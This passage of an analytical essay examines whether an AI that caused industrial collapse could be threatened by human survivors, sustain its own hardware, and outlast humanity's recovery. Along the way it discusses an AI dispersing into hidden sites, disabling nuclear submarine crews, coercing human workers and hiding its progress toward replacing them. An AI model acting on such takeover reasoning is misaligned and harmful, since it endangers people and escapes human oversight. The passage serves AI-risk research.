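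Insurgents also benefit from the weaknesses of the people they fight. Connable and Libicki treat desertion, defection and infiltration as some of the best signs of how a war is going. Machines controlled by a single AI would not get homesick or take bribes. They might have security flaws, but few survivors would have the skills and equipment to find them. A group of AIs with conflicting aims would be easier to divide, and one of them might even sponsor human fighters against another.

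All this makes survivors unlikely to win a war, but it doesn't settle how much damage they could do. The insurgency studies don't help much here, because they record who got their way politically rather than how much damage each side did. They also leave out people who never managed to start a war. Lyall and Wilson, for instance, count only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths and 100 casualties on each side. The 31 insurgent successes in 59 wars show that a government can lose despite having far more soldiers and weapons than its opponents, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that a defeated population could hurt whoever defeated it.

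### Villages, armed bands and missile submarines

How much harm survivors could do depends heavily on who they are. Most would probably live in isolated communities, such as farming villages, islands, or groups of families who had left the cities in time, and would spend nearly all their effort on food. Many wouldn't know where the AI's machines were, and those who did would have little to gain by going near them. These people seem unlikely to threaten the AI, at least until they begin to rebuild.

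Armed bands would be more of a nuisance. Former soldiers and police would have weapons, some training and a good knowledge of their region, and they could damage unguarded machines. An AI might hunt them to prevent this. But they couldn't replace stale fuel, spent ammunition, or experienced fighters who died or grew old. The insurgents studied in *Paths to Victory* could keep fighting for a decade because someone kept supplying them. Without suppliers, a band might be most dangerous in its first year.

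Survivors would be most dangerous if they were the remnant of a state and still held major weapons. A fighter aircraft is useless without its supply chain, but governments designed their nuclear forces to keep working after the state is gone. A country keeps missile submarines at sea so that an enemy who destroys its cities can still expect retaliation. Each British prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders, with orders to follow if an attack has wiped out the government. A crew of about 150 people could therefore do more damage than most armies in history, even with no country left to supply them.

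A remnant like this could also bargain in a way villagers couldn't, because it could use its weapons to punish an AI that broke a promise. Those weapons would also give the AI a strong reason to find the crew first, which may be why the drones in *AI 2027* hunt down sailors in submarines.

Remnants may not pose this danger for long. A submarine crew runs out of food in months, and complex weapons become unreliable without maintenance. The crew might not know what had happened, where the AI was, or whether an order came from a real commander. It might also refuse to fire if the strike would kill other survivors. A capable AI would presumably try to disable such forces before doing anything that could provoke them.

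A takeover gives the AIs effectively all power, so it is incomplete if a surviving crew could still destroy most of an AI's industry. By this definition, survivors of a completed takeover are harmless. That makes the premise true but less useful, because the AI would still have to deal with the crew. Industrial society could collapse well before the takeover was complete, and survivors could be very dangerous in the meantime.

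### How exposed the AI is

The same group of survivors could destroy one AI but pose no threat to another. An AI that runs in a few large data centres, on a power supply it can't easily repair, could lose nearly everything in a single attack. Cold Takes acknowledges that even a very large population of AIs could have this weakness, because people who realised what was happening could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers were.

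Karnofsky's answer is that the AIs would first acquire "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories and build up their defences. They could have many of these, some perhaps underground and some hidden inside ordinary companies. He was describing a conflict with a functioning civilisation. Survivors of a collapse would have far fewer ways to find such places, let alone attack them.

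Dispersal makes it much less likely that survivors could destroy all of an AI's sites. Suppose, very generously, that they have an even chance of destroying any given site, that success at one site doesn't change their chances at the others, and that the AI can recover from any site that remains. The chance of losing every site is then one in eight with three sites and about one in a million with twenty. Dispersal therefore lowers the chance of serious harm, *p*, and it also lowers the size of the loss, *L*, since losing one site in twenty removes about a twentieth of the AI's capacity.

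The calculation no longer holds if the sites share a weakness. Twenty data centres that depend on the same source of power or spare parts are in some ways a single site. To be safe, the AI would need to duplicate everything it couldn't run without, including the industry that makes replacement parts. Machine guards would help against armed bands but do little against a nuclear missile. Distance between sites is a better defence against that.

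The threat from survivors would mostly shrink with time. Just after a collapse, surviving forces have the most working weapons and the AI may have the fewest secure sites. Every year after that, the weapons decay and the AI can build more sites. An AI that could choose the timing would therefore spread out first and let industrial society collapse only afterwards, if at all. But it might not be able to choose if people discovered its plans early or started a nuclear war for their own reasons. The AI could then be left with a handful of damaged data centres, facing several armed remnants of states that knew where those data centres were.

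## Could an AI keep running after human industry stops?

Data centres currently depend on human labour. Technicians replace broken parts, tanker drivers deliver diesel, and many other people run the power stations, factories and mines that supply them. If industrial society collapsed and nothing took over these jobs, the AI's hardware would fail piece by piece, even if no survivor attacked it.

Whether an AI could keep running without human industry depends on which of these jobs it could already do when the collapse came, and on whether it could learn the rest before it ran out of working hardware.

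### Electricity, cooling and spare parts

Electricity would fail first. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second, and gas and coal plants need steady deliveries of fuel, so most grids would probably collapse within days without people. A typical data centre has batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with enough fuel for a few days.

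But an AI would need to keep only part of the grid working. Hydroelectric dams need no fuel deliveries, and the largest, the Three Gorges Dam in China, produces roughly 10 gigawatts on average. An AI with enough robots to staff one big dam and repair the lines running from it could power a large share of the chips that existed in early 2026. It could also reduce the power it needs by switching most of them off.

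Cooling depends on the same electricity. Without working pumps and fans, AI servers overheat within minutes and shut down to avoid damage. Cooling would be easier for an AI that had lost most of its power, because it would have less heat to remove. It could also run its chips slowly or use data centres in cold places, but someone would still have to replace worn-out pumps.

Estimates begin to differ widely over spare parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the networks that connect AI chips, cites a calculation that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the first network link would probably fail within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Such failures disrupt the training of large models, because one broken part can halt the whole job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) mentions that Meta had to restart the training of one model more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours.

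The five-year figure, however, is a pessimistic assumption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also gives a measured rate: at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of such links failed each month. At that rate a cluster of 100,000 would lose about two links a day instead of 55. An AI that only wanted to keep existing copies running could also lose a server without stopping the others.

Whole machines fail more often than links. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, IBM reported that 2 to 5 per cent of its AI hardware failed each month and that the manufacturer had to repair many of the faults. At those rates, a data centre without repairs would lose between 22 and 46 per cent of its machines in the first year and have between 5 and 30 per cent left after five years. But many of those faults are fixable, and a robot that could move good parts from one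 dead server to another would slow the decline a lot.

An AI that saw the collapse coming could also stockpile spare hardware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a large research computer in Illinois. It projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures of their GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. That figure assumes technicians return broken machines to service. Without them, the spares would keep the AI running for only a few more months, or perhaps a year or two.

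### How long would the chips last?

In an early essay on what an AI would need to outlive us, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that a GPU lasts five to seven years. Investors have since argued about whether AI companies will have to replace their chips sooner, which has produced both better evidence and some very poor evidence.

The most pessimistic estimate of an AI chip's lifespan is one to three years. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed specialist at Google's parent company, whose identity it could not confirm. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to an investor's anonymous post, which quoted an interviewee who had probably been paid to sound knowledgeable. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that two critics of the industry also put a chip's realistic life at two or three years. But the same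 article cites a Meta study in which 9 per cent of chips failed in a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average chip would last about 11 years.

Chips have short service lives mostly because companies retire them long before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre has a limited supply of electricity and a new chip can earn several times as much from the same power, running the old one wastes money even if it works perfectly. After a collapse, nobody would be selling better chips, so this reason for discarding old ones would disappear. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) estimates that chips have an economic life of three to five years and a physical life of five to ten.

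The longest good record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220, or 22 per cent, had at least one serious failure. Not every chip ran for the full seven years, so the seven-year failure rate was probably higher. A chip's position in its cabinet mattered a great deal, because cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 90 per cent of the best-cooled chips were still working after six years, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those higher up in the same bottom section. An AI that couldn't buy replacements would presumably keep its chips very cool.

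Modern chips draw more power than Titan's did and may wear out faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as the previous generation. These errors may not shorten the chips' lives much, since Cui found memory to be over thirty times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. A lifespan of five to seven years seems reasonable for chips that work hard in ordinary conditions, though chips whose owner is desperate to preserve them would probably last somewhat longer.

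To see what a given lifetime implies, suppose that chips fail at a constant rate and that their mean life is *m* years. The share still working after *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/*m*)

If chips last six years on average, about 19 per cent still work after 10 years and 4 per cent after 20. The table applies the formula to the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026. For comparison, it also uses mean lives of three years, the critics' figure, and 11 years, the figure implied by Meta's failure rate.

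| Mean life | Working after 10 years | Working after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4% (about 540,000) | 0.1% (about 19,000) |
| 6 years | 19% (about 2.8 million) | 4% (about 540,000) |
| 11 years | 40% (about 6 million) | 16% (about 2.4 million) |

Chips tend to fail more often as they age, rather than at a constant rate, so the figures for 20 years are probably too high for chips in continuous use. But an AI could keep most of its chips switched off in dry storage, where they age much more slowly, and bring them out as needed.

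Better software would also help. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who found that software updates could make a five-year-old chip two to three times as fast as it was when new. If chips last six years on average, doubling their efficiency makes up for about four years of failures. Such gains can't continue forever, but they mean the amount of thinking an AI can do may fall much more slowly than the number of working chips.

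A shortage of chips would not stop an AI quickly. If it could keep some electricity flowing, it might have ten or twenty years to learn to make new chips, which is a long time for something that works around the clock. But making chips is much harder than running a dam.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Making an advanced chip takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. AI Impacts notes that each step depends on a few companies, often on different continents, and that much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. Chip factories rely on makers of specialised machines and chemicals, which in turn rely on mines, refineries and ships.

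AI Impacts concludes from this that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would also destroy itself. Its essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts accepts that humans could lose that way but denies that the AI would have won, because both sides can lose a war.

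AI Impacts argues that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run everything on its own, but it couldn't be sure without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its whole future on skills it had never used. Robots with excellent hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have excellent hands and still can't do most manual jobs.

AI Impacts thinks people would notice if an AI practised running industry before human industry stopped. It is fairly easy to tell whether an AI is running a chip factory, though it may be very hard to detect lies about its goals.

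This is the weakest of the replies, because people might see the AI practicing and be delighted. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, with regulation and habit delaying them by a couple of years at most. The AI would then learn to run the supply chain as a paid job, with its owners' encouragement. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy grows this way, and the public sees it happening and mostly enjoys the results.

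AI Impacts also considers an AI that enslaves or persuades skilled workers until it has learned what they know. It thinks this is possible but much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the necessary people are spread across the world. That is a good point about an AI still trying to take power, but it is weaker once a takeover is complete, because the AI then controls all of those people.

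Finally, an AI might not mind dying. AI Impacts responds that the usual story about AI takeover assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it couldn't pursue if it were dead, and that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize the world. It adds that some danger remains, since some humans commit murder-suicide.

One reader complained that the essay never considers that the AI would be trying hard to solve these problems, and so misses obvious ways of easing them. The chip figures support this criticism. Five to seven years seems a much less firm deadline if the AI has stockpiled chips and keeps most of them in storage than if it runs every chip at full load until it fails.

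Even so, the central claim holds for an AI that depends on people. RAND likewise listed the ability to operate without people among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. A collapse that left a billion people alive would be nearly as bad for such an AI as extinction, because electrical engineers who had to spend all day looking for food couldn't maintain a grid.

### When could an AI do without people?

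To count as self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, AIs would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely, not just survive on a stockpile. They would begin by maintaining the power supply and the buildings. They could fit more copies onto the same chips for a while by making their code more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations to run them. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

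The second premise doesn't require all this. An AI whose numbers slowly shrank could still outlast a few thousand survivors, or at least remain far stronger than them for decades. But it would have reason to worry, because its position would weaken over time.

In Collier's interview for *Asterisk*, Cotra debated when AI could become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and robots for years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Both are well informed, so the gap between them mostly reflects how little anyone knows about automating an entire economy.

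Part of the disagreement is about how well robots can handle objects. Lee thinks current humanoid robots are nowhere near as skilled at this as humans. Robots can dance fairly easily, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right force, and robots lack the many touch sensors of a human hand. Cotra suspects that the greater problem is the software controlling the robots, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Lee grants that robot hands might not need to be very good, since one could redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something".

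Lee worries more about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects maintenance is part of the reason. For most factory jobs, he says, it is cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts. That would automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work and leave people doing the rest for a long time.

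Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on much of this know-how, because automating it is profitable, and that future AIs may be good enough at learning to start badly and improve by trial and error.

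The profit motive to automate is strongest in the chip factories. Collier pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure products further up the supply chain, where companies may never bother to train an AI for each job. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn these tasks together, much as language models learned both coding and essay writing from broad training. This may be the most important disagreement between the two sides, because an industry can stop when a single cheap part is missing.

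Cotra also thinks AI might bypass robots, because very capable systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves using common elements. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Bacteria prove that self-copying machines can exist, but not that anyone could design one quickly.

Both said the number of robots was worth watching, and Lee said that a rapid rise, even in fairly mediocre humanoids, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since risen rapidly. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Nobody knows the exact number. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments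 Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 to over 30,000, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry leader's figure of more than 40,000. Counterpoint's figure for those six months was over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

Most of these robots are not doing industrial work. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and education took more than 60 per cent of them, guiding visitors or shoppers took another 19 per cent, and manufacturing took 13 per cent, or roughly 3,000 robots worldwide (Yang, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, 2026). The largest maker, AgiBot, made a point close to Lee's when it told reporters that building a working prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including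 AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Suppose it needs ten million, that makers ship about 50,000 in 2026, and that shipments then double every year. Total shipments would pass ten million in 2033. If each robot lasted a year, the number in use would reach ten million only about a year later, because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. If each lasted a week, it would take until about 2040. So durability matters less than one might expect while production keeps doubling, but far more once production levels off, as it eventually does for most products. The calculation also assumes that the robots can do the work, which is harder to achieve than building enough of them.

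The 2026 figures therefore support Cotra's view of how fast the number of robots can grow, but they are little evidence of whether those robots could run a mine. As of late 2026, an AI still could not maintain itself for long after an industrial collapse unless it could improvise.

### Could an AI rebuild from scraps?

People who write about AI risk have argued online over how little an AI would need to start again. In an extreme case one of them proposed, every human dies at once, leaving a single AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip wired to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

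The proponent saw no reason this arrangement had to fail soon. Solar panels can last 30 years, and well-treated chips can perhaps last for decades. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can already vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Chip-making would come much later, and it needn't copy today's industry, which has optimised for low cost at the expense of simplicity. The AI could print circuits using a slower method that needs far simpler machines, and make up for the slowness by filling warehouses with them.

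A sceptic objected that robots, panels and chips all depend on modern logistics and would stop working within weeks or months. The grid would fail within days, leaving the AI without power for any of its projects. Unless the AI had already automated the economy, the sceptic expected it to need at least 300 to 3,000 years to mass-produce robots.

The sceptic had overlooked the AI's solar panels, which meant it didn't rely on the grid. After learning this, the sceptic agreed that the AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

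Even with this concession, much depends on how many chips one AI needs. The estimate of 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100 equivalents works out at nearly 700 watts each. A rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, counting nights and clouds, so one such chip would need about ten panels and a set of batteries, which a single house could supply. But if an AI as able as von Neumann needed a thousand chips working closely together, it would need ten thousand panels and a fast network to run at all, and two robots would be far too small a crew. The sceptic did expect the first very capable AIs to need more computing power than the proponent assumed.

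Lee guesses that restarting the chip industry could take decades. If it took 30 years and chips lasted six years on average, about 100,000 of the 15 million chips would still work at the end. That would be a sizeable workforce if one chip is enough to run an AI as capable as John von Neumann. However, Lee's guess was about people working with the rest of the economy intact, and an AI would have to revive mining, metals and chemicals as well. Robots are likely to be a tighter limit than chips, because millions of AI chips exist but only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, many of which would have flat batteries.

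The case also assumes that everyone is dead. Survivors would want the same solar panels, batteries and tools as the AI, and they could easily stop a robot gathering them alone. An AI reduced to scavenging would therefore have far more reason to fear a nearby village than an AI with its own factories would.

### If the AI still needs workers

Robots could do most of the physical work while people do the rest. This case falls between full self-sufficiency and scavenging, and may be more likely than either. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the labour of tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to track how that number falls.

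She asked Lee whether an AI with millions of robots might get by with only thousands of people. They would need little training, because each would wear a camera and an earpiece and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that such a society could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world and people have to be there to do them, even at a mine in Chile that needs a person for only 1 per cent of the work.

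If an AI depended on tens of millions of workers at mines, ports and power lines on every continent, it would have to keep large parts of industrial society going. Those workers need food, housing, roads and medicine, and most of them have families, so industrial society would not have fully collapsed. If the AI needed only a few thousand workers, they could live in a handful of guarded towns while everything outside fell apart. Only then would the AI have to consider both useful humans and bands of survivors.

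In the earlier inequality, *g* is negative for killing a worker the AI needs, because the AI loses the labour. These workers are therefore safer than other survivors, and they can bargain with the AI. If only a few hundred technicians can keep a chip factory running, they can refuse to work unless the AI feeds their relatives or leaves a particular valley alone. Such a deal might also benefit survivors elsewhere who don't know about it.

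How much the workers could get from the AI depends on how easily it could replace them. Tacit knowledge helps them, because nobody can take over a job that only one person understands. But if the AI supplies all the knowledge through the earpiece, any healthy adult can do the work and a striker is easy to dismiss. People outside the towns would then have some value as a reserve of labour, which would give the AI a reason to leave them alive but weaken the bargaining position of the workers inside. The AI could also use force, as the Germans did against the Dutch strikers in 1943, but it would have to be careful with workers who handled equipment it couldn't replace.

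Cotra has another reason to worry about an AI needing relatively few people. While an AI needs tens of millions of people, its dependence on them protects humanity as a whole. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands, it might coerce them or find enough volunteers, and it would no longer need anyone else's consent, so its dependence would protect almost nobody.

Workers could not count on this protection for long, because one of their most valuable jobs would be helping to build the robots that replaced them. This would give them a strong reason to work slowly and the AI a strong reason to hide how close it was to finishing. The AI might not know for certain itself. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the last few human workers are irreplaceable. An AI that wrongly judged them replaceable might not discover its mistake until they were gone.

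## Would survivors recover, and how long would it take?

The premise that survivors cannot rebuild in time is mainly about industry, because farming villages would pose little threat to an AI with its own factories. Most of the research deals with the earlier question of whether survivors of a collapse would last at all. If they died out within a generation, the AI could safely ignore them.

### RAND's study of extinction

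Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they ended up thinking it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone.

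The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a RAND report that examined three threats. The report found that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if it used every warhead in the world. Pandemics could plausibly cause extinction, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but deliberate interference with the climate could, if nobody stopped it. The report concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

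A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to keep going after society had collapsed. This is one reason the RAND team thinks it would need an objective to cause extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people.

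This partly supports the argument about survivors, because killing the last people is a separate task from bringing down society, and an AI without extinction as an objective might never start it. But some of the requirements get easier to meet after a collapse. The AI would have few people left to hide from, and if it was still running several years later, it could evidently operate without most of humanity.

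### Would the survivors die out anyway?

The most detailed study of what happens if nobody hunts the survivors is *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* by Luisa Rodriguez (2020). Rodriguez defines collapse as the near-total failure of industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government worldwide for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes that might cause such a collapse and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

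| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

A commenter gives the chance of extinction in the 90 per cent case as 1 to 10 per cent. Rodriguez says extinction is 10 to 20 per cent more likely in the worst case. If those are percentage points, the chance in the worst case is 11 to 30 per cent. The text once calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case, which another commenter took to be a slip because it contradicts the rest of the study. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

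Survivors would first need food. Rodriguez estimates that the goods left in shops and warehouses would feed billions of people for several months to a year. A smaller population could live on them for longer, and would have time to learn to farm and fish. Rodriguez calls this the "grace period", a term from *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation by Lewis Dartnell, who helped supervise the study. With 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would last at least 50 years if they never went off, so the limit is how long they keep.

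Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez assumes that at least a tenth of them could continue after the mildest of the three catastrophes, though a commenter thought this estimate was far too low. City dwellers would find it harder to feed themselves. More than a hundred well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit lived well, because the men lacked the Inuit's skills. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that would have saved this and similar expeditions, and found almost all of them. But a starving family would need to have the right book and get the technique right in time.

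In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in the northern hemisphere but only by 5 to 10 degrees in the south, and the cooling passes within about ten years. People could probably still farm in parts of Australia and New Zealand. One commenter said that the crops that could tolerate a cold spell in the tropics mostly grow far from there, so somebody would have to bring them.

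Commenters disputed the study's predictions about violence more than any other part. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after earthquakes and floods, but those people expect help to arrive. Rodriguez expects that after a worldwide collapse, armed groups would fight over the remaining food until there was enough for everyone still alive, and then mostly stop. In the mildest case, this would reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. Commenters replied that people also fight for revenge, for power, or because they fear that their neighbours will strike first, motives that don't go away when everyone has enough to eat.

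Another commenter thought a die-off on that scale made no sense, because half as many people need half as much food and can farm the better half of the land with the better half of the machines. Food production per head did not collapse because of the Black Death. A third replied that in a pandemic this deadly, workers would probably stay at home, and industry would stop even though enough people were alive to run it. The commenters disagree about how many billions would die, but hardly any of them expect fighting over food to kill everyone.

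### Safety in scattered groups

Rodriguez's main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate places. If there are *n* groups, and each has a chance *f* of dying out regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that they all die out is

*f*^*n*

Suppose that 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99 per cent risk for each, it rises to 45 per cent. But Rodriguez thinks groups of that size would have at most a 90 per cent chance of dying out, which lowers the chance of losing all 80 to about 1 in 5,000.

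These reassuring numbers depend almost entirely on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Let *q* be the chance of some common disaster that kills all the groups together. The chance of extinction is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*^*n*

However many groups there are, the chance that they all fail can't be lower than *q*, the chance that a single cause makes them all fail. A drought or a local outbreak of disease adds almost nothing to *q*, because it affects one region. An opponent looking for all the groups could add a great deal.

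Rodriguez says the work is preliminary and lists the time spent on each part. Rodriguez spent one hour on whether scattered groups would find one another, and one or two hours on conflict in each of the first two cases. The conclusion that 800 million people would not all die still seems safe, but the estimates for the worst case deserve much less confidence.

### How few people are too few?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of surviving long-term. Below it, inbreeding makes harmful inherited conditions more common, and a bad winter or a run of mostly male births can wipe out the group. Rodriguez puts the minimum for humans at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A commenter traced these figures to a paper on collapse by the economist Robin Hanson and the research it cites. The commenter thought the true number was probably lower,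 because quite badly inbred people could survive and have children.

Other estimates of the minimum population are higher, including Vermeer's of a few thousand. Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding animals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. These numbers assume that every adult is equally likely to breed, so the real population usually has to be several times larger. Estimates that account for fires, droughts and disease are often in the thousands.

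The estimates differ largely because they cover different things. Rodriguez's figure concerns genetic diversity and treats natural disasters separately, which one commenter noted is a narrower use of "minimum viable population" than usual. A population below the minimum can also survive. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Their ancestors had the advantage of living in a working medieval society.

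The number of survivors matters less than whether enough of them can meet. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, some 50 kilometres across, to find another. Rodriguez thinks that many bands would find others within a generation, since people tend to gather at rivers, along roads and in ruined cities where there are things to salvage. They could also light fires on hills or repair radios. Bands might avoid one another for fear of infection, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of them would all stay apart for decades.

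### Regaining numbers

Once the survivors are secure, growth is a matter of compound interest. A population that grows at a rate *r* each year goes from *N*₀ to *N* in

*t* = ln(*N*/*N*₀) / ln(1 + *r*)

years. The table starts from the 800,000 survivors of Rodriguez's worst case. Eight million is roughly the population of Britain when its industrial revolution began, and eight billion is close to the world's population today.

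| Growth per year | To 8 million | To 80 million | To 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,300 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 460 years | 930 years |
| 2% | 120 years | 230 years | 470 years |

Estimates of recovery time depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez uses the world's fastest-ever population growth rate, about 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and gets a tenfold increase roughly every hundred years. For a farming population, the interview gives 240 years for the same increase, which implies growth of nearly 1 per cent a year.

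Population growth of 1 or 2 per cent a year seems achievable for survivors who are left in peace. This is much faster than growth between the beginnings of agriculture and 1700, when the world's population grew by something like 0.04 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly 6,000 years. But most farmers in that period lived on land that was already full, and infections killed a large share of their children. Survivors would have more good land than they could use, and would know to boil water and wash their hands. European settlers in colonial North America, who also had plenty of land, doubled their numbers about every 25 years.

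The growth might not begin straight away. Rodriguez expects natural shocks to reduce the 800,000 to tens of thousands in the first few decades. If they fell to 80,000 and then grew at 1 per cent a year, they would need another 230 years to get back to 800,000.

### Regaining industry

A society can industrialise with far fewer than eight billion people. Britain did so with fewer than ten million, though it could draw on trade and colonies across the world. But a large population doesn't guarantee industry, since the world had hundreds of millions of people for many centuries before anyone built a useful steam engine.

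One advantage survivors would have over the first people to industrialise is the material left behind. They wouldn't need to mine iron for a long time, because they could melt down the steel in cities, and a salvaged lathe or precision screw would save decades of work. People under siege in the Bosnian war used car parts to generate electricity from rivers, and prisoners of war in the 1940s built radio receivers out of razor blades, pencils and scraps of foil.

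The other is knowledge. Perhaps 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Rodriguez argues in the interview that the most useful knowledge is usually also the most widespread. Few people can do brain surgery, but millions know that germs cause disease. About 99.99 per cent of people would have to die before Rodriguez would start to expect that nobody was left who could do some essential jobs.

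Knowledge can still disappear, as it did in some isolated societies that forgot how to build boats. In a small community, most pupils end up a little less skilled than their teacher, and there may be nobody talented enough to make up for the loss. Having an example to copy doesn't always help either. The Romans left concrete buildings standing all over Europe, but builders didn't make comparable concrete again until about 1800. Survivors would, however, have many manuals, which those builders lacked.

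Survivors' biggest disadvantage would be fuel. People have already burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, and extracting what remains often takes deep mines or offshore rigs. Survivors could use charcoal, water power and wind instead. Charcoal burns hot enough to make steel, but making it takes a great deal of forest, so it might support only a little industry. Fertiliser would also be harder to get, because farmers have used much of the most accessible phosphate rock and rain has washed a lot of that phosphate into the sea.

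One commenter on Rodriguez's study argued that an economy based on salvage shrinks every year, gives people little chance to learn useful skills and rewards whoever can seize the best ruins. After the Soviet Union broke up, some owners made more money by selling a factory for scrap than by running it. If survivors spent the grace period fighting over leftovers, they could use them up without learning how to make replacements.

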